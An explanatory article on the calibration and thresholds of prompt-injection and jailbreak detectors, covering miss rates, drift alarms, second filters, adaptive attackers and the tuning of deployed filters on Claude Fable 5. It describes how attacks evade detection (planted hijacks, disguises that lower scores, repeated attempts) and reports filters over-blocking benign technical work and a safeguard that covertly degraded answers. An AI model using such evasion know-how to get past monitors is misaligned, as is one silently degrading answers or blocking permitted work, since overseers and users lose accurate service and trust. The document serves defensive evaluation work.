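Biswas measured what happens to a threshold when the attacks change. The study covers three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier and Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts, for a false-positive rate of 1%. The thresholds came out at 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the 86M model and 0.021 for the 22M model. Biswas then kept them fixed for five test conditions, one of which was the original collection of direct injections. Four of the five contain attacks, and the miss rates there were:

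| | Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (original source) | 263 | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 60 | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hijacks planted in documents | 150 | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 14% | 1% | 8% |

A hijack here is an instruction that changes the model's task but contains nothing harmful, such as telling it to answer in another language. Prompt Guard's misses on hijacks are partly due to Meta's narrower labelling rule.

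Every detector already missed more than half of the attacks from the original source, so shift alone does not explain the high miss rates. Jailbreaks were easier to detect, probably because they resemble the detectors' training data. The false-positive rate also rose, from 1% to between 3% and 40% on benign documents. On NotInject's harmless prompts, the fifth condition, it was 13% to 46%.

The missed attacks had very low scores. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where M is the set of attacks that score below the threshold:

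S = (1/|M|)·Σ (1 − p_i)

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses to average. However, a missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity can't be lower than 1 minus the threshold, which is 0.996 for the 86M model. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had mean scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, which is 2 to 30 times below the thresholds.

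Severity also depends on the scale of the scores. A temperature of 5 would raise a missed attack's score from 0.002 to 0.22 and lower its contribution to severity from 0.998 to 0.78. If the threshold moved with the scores, the detector would still miss the same attacks.

High severity also doesn't prove poor calibration. The invented day used for the three bands had perfectly calibrated scores, yet its 17 missed attacks had a severity of 0.9995. When attacks are rare, a calibrated filter gives most requests a score near zero, and a few of those requests are attacks. The danger comes when these low-scoring attacks are more common than their scores imply.

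### Why ordinary ECE can hide the misses

Biswas also proves that a filter can have an ECE close to zero even if it is confident that every attack it misses is safe. Suppose it misses m attacks among N inputs and gives each missed attack a score p of at most e, where e is tiny. Severity is the average of 1 − p over these attacks, so it is at least 1 − e.

The same m misses add at most m/N to ECE, where N is the total number of inputs. If k of them fall in a bin with n inputs, they raise its attack rate by at most k/n. ECE weights the bin by n/N, so they add at most k/N to the total, and summing over all the bins gives m/N. If the number of benign inputs grows while m stays the same, m/N approaches zero, but severity stays at 1 − e or higher. The whole ECE also approaches zero as long as the benign inputs have accurate scores.

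In the example service, a filter that scored every request zero would miss all 100 attacks a day and still have an ECE of only 0.1%.

As an alternative, Biswas calculates calibration error on attacks alone. With no benign inputs in the set, this reduces to

attack-only error = 1 − (mean score of all attacks)

On planted scams and misinformation, the 86M model had an ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, but its error on attacks alone was 0.907. Biswas concludes that a detector could pass a standard calibration audit while being badly miscalibrated on attacks.

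The contrast is real, but an ECE of 0.062 is unimpressive at this base rate. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so scoring every document zero would have given an ECE of 0.072. This was also the planted-attack test in which the low threshold worked best, catching 78% of the attacks. The 22M model is a better example of the danger of relying on ECE, since its ordinary ECE was 0.066 but it missed 90% of the same attacks.

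Attack-only error measures how low attacks score, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. It would be 0.63 for the perfectly calibrated scores of the invented day, and zero for a filter that scored every input 1. An operator should therefore read attack-only error together with the false-positive rate.

### Harmful wording or injection structure?

To find out why the detectors missed planted instructions, Biswas varied two things separately. The instructions were either harmful or harmless in wording, and they stood either alone or inside an ordinary document. The mean scores were:

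| | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised planted instructions would give higher scores to instructions inside documents, but none of the detectors did so to any useful extent. Biswas concludes that they react to harmful content rather than to the structure of an injection.

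The 86M model fits that account well, since harmful wording raised its score in both settings. ProtectAI's detector fits it less well, because it scored harmless wording higher when the instructions stood alone. The surrounding document mattered more than the wording. In a follow-up, an instruction scored 0.007 inside a coherent 600-character document and 0.600 inside 600 characters of meaningless padding.

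About 40% of all the injected instructions succeeded against two small open models with no other defence, and those that detection missed succeeded about as often as those it caught. Biswas also found that deliberately reworded attacks evaded detection more often, although fewer of them then worked.

### Missed attacks in the safe band

An uncertain band helps with attacks that the filter is unsure about. An attack that scores 0.002 is far below a lower cut-off of 0.1, so the filter allows it without review. Lowering the cut-off enough to include it would also send most benign requests to review, much as eBay had to escalate over 90% of the inputs in its test.

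The operator also can't rely on the estimated number of misses to detect new attacks that the filter scores as safe. On the invented day, the scores in the safe band added up to 17, so the operator expected to miss 17 attacks. If 100 attacks of a new kind arrived and each scored 0.0001, the estimate would rise by only 0.01, while the actual number of misses would rise by 100.

### Random audits

An operator can check the safe band by having people label a random sample of its requests. Requests are sampled regardless of score, so an attack that the filter confidently scored as safe is as likely to be included as any other request in the band. If one request in 1,000 is a missed attack, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, by the rule of three.

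This check is not very sensitive. The safe band on the invented day held 98,000 requests, so a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 98 missed attacks, almost as many attacks as the service normally receives in a day. At the actual rate of 17 misses in 98,000, the same sample would have only a 41% chance of containing an attack, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 17,300 requests.

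Audits are still worth doing to find large failures. With the costs used earlier, 3,000 reviews cost as much as 1,500 false alarms, while missing 98 attacks a day costs as much as 9,800 false alarms a day. But an audit finds an attack only after the model has processed it, and only if the auditor recognises it. A single targeted attack will almost certainly not be in the sample.

### Recalibration and retraining

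The operator can use recent labels to refit the temperature and move the thresholds. These labels have to include random samples from the safe band. If they come only from the review queue, they miss the attacks that the filter allowed with low risk scores, and the refitted scores will look better than they are.

Recalibration works when the scores still tend to rank attacks above harmless traffic. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on the planted hijacks but missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold. Its false-positive rate at that threshold was 0.1%, under the 1% budget, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks within the budget.

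The other detectors ranked the hijacks poorly, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.63. When Biswas reset their thresholds to a 1% false-positive rate on the benign documents, the miss rates rose to 96–100%. The old thresholds had caught more only because they allowed far more false alarms.

Refitting the temperature can't fix this. Suppose the calibration set that gave a temperature of 2.89 gains eight attacks of a new kind, each with a logit of −4. Ten of the 18 inputs at that logit are now attacks. Refitting gives a temperature of 13.9 and scores of 0.57 at +4 and 0.43 at −4, but the actual attack rates are 80% and 56%. Platt scaling could match both rates, but the new attacks would still have the same score as the benign inputs at −4.

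The operator's own changes can also alter the false-positive rate at a given threshold. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), updating the model whose activations a probe reads can shift the probe's scores without changing their ranking. Resetting the threshold on benign inputs then restores the false-positive rate only if those inputs come from the same population the operator used to validate that rate.

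If the filter's scores no longer reliably rank harmful traffic above harmless traffic, retraining is a better use of new labels than temperature scaling. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports this result for text classifiers moved to new social media platforms. Temperature scaling needed a few hundred labelled posts from each platform, and retraining on labelled posts restored far more of the classifiers' ability to tell the classes apart.

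Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used jailbreaks and benign chats from 2023 to test retraining. The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month's data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that wasn't retrained.

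Retraining the detector on its own verdicts worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues drew most of them from 76 templates on a public website, in proportion to their changing popularity. The data contained no examples of two kinds of automatically generated attack, and the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only attacks that produced harmful output. This kind of retraining can't correct such misses, because when the detector confidently misses an attack, it labels the attack benign and then learns from that label.

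### Alarms on score drift

A drift alarm compares recent scores with a stored sample from normal traffic and needs no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four safety classifiers. The alarm used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. In each of 800 runs, the traffic switched from benign prompts to a different set, mostly of harmful ones. The alarm always went off eventually, and with a window of 100 scores it took about 40 inputs on average. The result didn't count in 106 runs because the alarm went off before the switch or during a matching run with no switch.

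Real attacks rarely replace all of the traffic. If a share w of the inputs changes, the cumulative distribution of scores can move by at most w. In the example service, it would move by at most 0.001 even if every attack were of a new kind. The cumulative distributions of two samples of 100 scores from identical traffic typically differ by about 0.12, so detecting the change would take well over a million scores.

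Leong's simulations show the same limit. The windowed alarm went off reliably only when about 20% of the traffic changed. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs, but 4% is still 40 times the share of attacks in the example service.

The alarm also reacts to variety in benign traffic. When Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, the share of attack-free runs that set it off rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. If an attack scores like a benign request, no test on the scores alone can distinguish the two. With 22 attacks made to score as safe on one classifier, the alarm on that classifier failed in 38 of 40 runs.

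*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes estimating whether each verdict is correct under the operator's written policy, and monitoring that estimate for drift instead of the raw score. This also requires no labels, but the estimate may itself fail on new kinds of attack.

### A second filter

A second filter can catch attacks that the first one confidently allows if the two have different weaknesses. Leong tested other classifiers on 49 attacks that a DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, and a classifier with DeBERTa's architecture but different training flagged 46. The second filter therefore doesn't need a different architecture, but four classifiers are too few to show which differences are essential.

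These attacks targeted only the first classifier. When Leong aimed attacks at two related classifiers at once, 11 of 20 evaded both. Filters can also share a weakness even when no attacker targets them together. All three released detectors that Biswas tested were weak on planted hijacks, and so was the language-model judge.

Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that looks at behaviour instead of wording. If a model gives a harmful response, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request and tests whether the jailbreak also works with other harmful requests. Among attacks that produced harmful output, it caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind and 79% of the other, far more than the retrained detector did. The monitor cannot prevent the first harmful response unless the system holds responses back, and it does poorly on jailbreaks written for a single request.

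A second filter also adds false alarms. Leong measured a false-positive rate of 0.7% for GPT-4o mini on benign prompts. A filter with that rate could add as many as 700 false alarms a day in the example service.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike ordinary users, can adapt their requests to the filter's scores. If an attack fails, they can change it and try again, and they keep using whatever gets through. Suppose one in 1,000 calibration requests with a certain low score is an attack. Once attackers learn which attacks receive that score, they can send more of them, which raises that proportion. Neither a larger calibration set nor a more flexible curve helps, because attackers change their requests in response to the deployed filter.

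A miss rate also understates the risk when attackers can try repeatedly. If the filter misses 10% of attacks, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. If other attackers copy the successful version, the filter will miss every copy, whatever its average miss rate on past attacks.

Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers are unaware of the detector or don't try to evade it, so their 5.5% miss rate measures slow drift, not deliberate evasion. The false-positive rate is more stable, because most benign users have no reason to react to the filter. An operator can keep checking it on fresh benign traffic, but a measured miss rate applies only to the attacks in the test.

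## How have deployed filters traded false alarms against missed attacks?

Developers who run filters on real traffic sometimes publish how much of it they block, but rarely how many attacks get through. Anthropic has published the fullest record. It has reported on its filters since January 2025, and in 2026 it changed the filters on one model, Claude Fable 5, several times. Anthropic measured most of the figures itself.

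### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on examples written by a language model. The model wrote them from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One filter read the user's input, and another scored the response as it was being generated.

Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in their prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field. An improved version with the same constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.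 It also cut the success rate of a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. All these figures are self-reported.

Sharma and colleagues chose the chemical-weapons thresholds by trying many pairs for the two filters and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit capped extra false alarms at 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

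A filter can have a low false-alarm rate on average but a high one for a particular group. The same filters flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions without letting more attacks through. Much of the problem therefore came from the classifier's limited ability to interpret chemistry questions, which changing the threshold cannot improve.

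Cunningham and colleagues ran their two-stage 2026 successor for a month on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without enforcing them. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 50 a day in the example service. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the system would have refused about one in 110 of the escalated requests.

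Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures come from different thresholds. When they set up the older design themselves, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Most of the apparent drop in refusals therefore doesn't come from the new architecture.

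The final system uses about a thirtieth of the compute that the older design used. It may also be harder to break, but the evidence for that is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. Even if the final system were as vulnerable as the older one, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

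### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's outputs. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

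*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the filters to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A developer can widen such a margin by lowering the cut-off on a risk score or by labelling borderline requests as harmful in the training data, but Anthropic has published no cut-offs.

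The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers an attack's logit by 2. A filter meant to catch attacks with logits above 0 can still catch the disguised ones if it blocks at −2, which means lowering the cut-off from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.12. It then also blocks every benign request that scores between 0.12 and 0.5. The lower cut-off works only if the disguise has a limited effect on the score.

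In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches.

The filters are supposed to block everything in the top two categories. Anthropic expected many low-risk requests to pass but admitted that the filters still blocked "a large fraction" of them. It gave no percentage for any category.

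At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is not a false-positive rate, because a session can contain many requests and the figure includes attacks as well as false alarms. It also averages over all users, from biologists to people who never mention biology.

### Complaints and independent tests

Independent testers saw far more blocking on technical work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects their results:

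| Tester or test | Blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, a mix of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI also scored Fable in two ways on GPQA Diamond. Fable got 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when every block counted as a failure, so the filters must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. These figures are shares of test questions, not of ordinary requests. Some of the cybersecurity tasks were probably the kind Anthropic meant to block.

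Complaints about Claude Fable 5 began within hours of its launch. Much of the anger described in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) was about a safeguard that could deliberately weaken the model's answers, without telling the user, when a request concerned the development of leading language models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, objected that the limits would hamper people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

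Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In a post to developers, Anthropic (2026) warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would cause more false alarms for a while. But a hidden false alarm harms the user more than a visible one, because someone who doesn't know an answer is degraded may rely on it.

Biology and security users faced open restrictions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash over the rerouting of questions in both fields. In its help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. The filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

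### Moving the boundary or training a better classifier

A developer can reduce false alarms by moving the boundary, either with a higher cut-off or with a narrower definition of what to block. Either may let more attacks through, whereas a better classifier need not. Anthropic's changes to Fable were often a mixture:

| Date (2026) | Kind of change | Effect on blocking | Evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
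| June 9, launch | Boundary, set very wide | Under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak found |
| July 1, cyber | New classifier, wider coverage | More benign coding requests flagged | Over 99% of one technique blocked |
| August 7, biology | Narrower boundary and retrained classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No rate given |
| September 1, cyber | Narrower boundary and updated safeguards | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | No critical jailbreak found |
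| November 9, both | Not specified | About 55% fewer blocks | Described as equally robust |

Every percentage in the table is self-reported.

The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic brought Fable back on July 1 with an extra classifier trained on the reported technique. The figure of over 99% applies only to that technique, and Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it tested or how many more benign requests the filter now flags. The filter caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off would have done the same, so the results don't show that the filter got better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones.

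Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. By its own account, it therefore accepted more false alarms to block behaviour that posed little extra danger. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The August change is better documented. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the launch version blocked almost all biology queries. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork could now pass, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Part of the 85%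 reduction therefore came from restricting fewer topics and part from a classifier that could follow the new boundary, but Anthropic does not report how much each contributed.

The company's only statement about missed attacks is that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Misses can't be inferred from the size of the reduction in blocks, because attacks are so rare. If one in 1,000 of the blocked biology requests had been an attack, letting all of them through would have reduced the number of blocks by only 0.1%.

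Anthropic's August post applied the 85% figure to all biology fallbacks, but its later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The later announcement also introduced the September change, which allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic describes the result as 60% fewer false positives, but some of that reduction comes from allowing a kind of request that it used to block on purpose.

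In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. The filters triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Both facts fit the cost-based threshold, since a missed attack does more harm when the model can help the attacker more.

The November update, Fable 5.2, may be the clearest example of a better classifier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology compared with Fable 5.1. Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, so the range of blocked topics doesn't seem to have changed much. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier has improved, but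 the report gives no miss rate for either version.

Miss rates at each setting are the most important figures missing from the sequence. Anthropic published other evidence of robustness at launch. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and an unnamed partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. None of these tests compared a wide margin with a narrow one, so outsiders can't tell how many extra attacks the wide margin stopped.

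### Fallback and verified access

A false alarm costs less if a weaker model answers the request than if the user gets a refusal. Let f be the share of a refusal's cost that remains when the weaker model answers, and let h be the share of a miss's harm that an attacker could still do with the weaker model. For a request with probability p of being an attack, fallback costs (1 − p)·f·C_FP + p·h·C_FN, while letting the strong model answer costs p·C_FN. Fallback is the cheaper choice when

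p > f·C_FP / (f·C_FP + (1 − h)·C_FN)

If a miss costs as much as 100 refusals of benign requests, the threshold changes as follows:

| Response to a flagged request | f | h | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Fallback to a harmless model | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Fallback to a model with half the danger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| Fallback to a model with 90% of the danger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0099 |

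A good fallback model therefore justifies a much lower cut-off and many more false alarms, but not if it is nearly as dangerous as the stronger model. Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5, which it says lacks Fable's level of biological capability, and cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

The independent tests suggest f can be small for questions and larger for long tasks. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8's answers recovered 38 percentage points that refusals would have lost. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap only roughly measures the loss.

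Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves, and without it a blocked request stops. In the chat apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and Fable may then block it again because the original request is still there.

Verified access works differently, because it changes the probability that a request is an attack. Anthropic observes that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ in who does it and with what authorisation. The filter can't determine either from the request. Suppose a request to test a system has a 5% chance of being an attack when it comes from an unknown user. If vetting cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 100 among approved users, the same request from one of them has about a 0.05% chance. At the refusal threshold of 0.0099 (0.99%), the filter should block the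 request from the unknown user and allow it from the approved one.

Vetting also removes many of the most harmful false alarms from general traffic, because the professionals who would suffer most from a block have another route. That makes a low cut-off for everyone else easier to justify. But vetting helps only those who are admitted. At launch, only a small group had access to Mythos 5. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in security and biomedical research could apply through two expanded verification programs. Independent researchers and small teams may find it harder to qualify, and a stolen account would give an attacker the same access as its owner.

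### Was the wide margin justified?

Anthropic's best argument is about biology. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a skilled attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If a missed attack is as bad as a million false alarms, the filter should block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. If one biology request in 100,000 is an attack, the average biology request has ten times that chance. The filter should then block almost all biology requests until it can reliably identify the safe ones. By the rule of three, showing that a group of requests is below the threshold would take about three million labelled requests with no attacks.

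A wide margin also let most people use the model sooner. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have meant fewer false alarms, but Anthropic estimates that it would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for users in every other field.

The users' best argument is that a false alarm can do more harm than inconveniencing one user. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), welcomed the release because defenders need to work as fast as attackers. By the same reasoning, blocking a defender may leave a vulnerability open for an attacker to find, so a false alarm can contribute to a successful attack. False alarms also mostly harm the people whose work the model could help most, which an average over all sessions does not show.

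A per-request calculation also leaves out the harm from lost trust. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the hidden safeguard strengthened the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Users who believe this may dismiss later restrictions even when the danger is real.

The case for a wide margin is strong for biological weapons but much weaker for cyber tasks that other available models can already do. The 85% cut within two months suggests that the launch filter blocked many requests with little benefit to safety, but only if misses did not rise. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether they did.

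### A vendor's default cut-off

Filter vendors leave much of this trade-off to their customers. SusFactor, a commercial filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections, returns a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and has a default threshold of 0.5. Its vendor, 0DIN, reports in *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic* that this setting catches 88% of attacks and flags 9% of benign prompts. In that title, "calibrating" means choosing a threshold, not turning scores into probabilities.

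0DIN says that if 1% of prompts are attacks, only about one in 11 flagged prompts is an attack, so it advises against automatic blocking at the default threshold without allowing for this. In the example service, where 0.1% of prompts are attacks, the filter would catch 88 attacks a day and raise 8,991 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, blocking at the default threshold does slightly more harm than having no filter (equivalent to 10,191 false alarms a day, against 10,000).

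As an illustration, 0DIN suggests allowing prompts that score below 0.5, blocking those above a high threshold such as 0.9, and sending the rest to review. It recommends setting the actual thresholds on the customer's own labelled traffic. Most SusFactor scores are very close to 0 or 1, so few prompts will go to review, and small changes to a threshold around 0.5 hardly matter. A very low false-positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which misses many more attacks.

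0DIN recommends a labelled sample of at least 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, or 1,000 of each to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 5%. By the rule of three, 100 benign prompts can't confirm a false-positive rate below about 3%. Customers can also put a price on each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, provided they reweight the sample to match real traffic. 0DIN advises repeating the process about once a quarter and after every new version of the filter.
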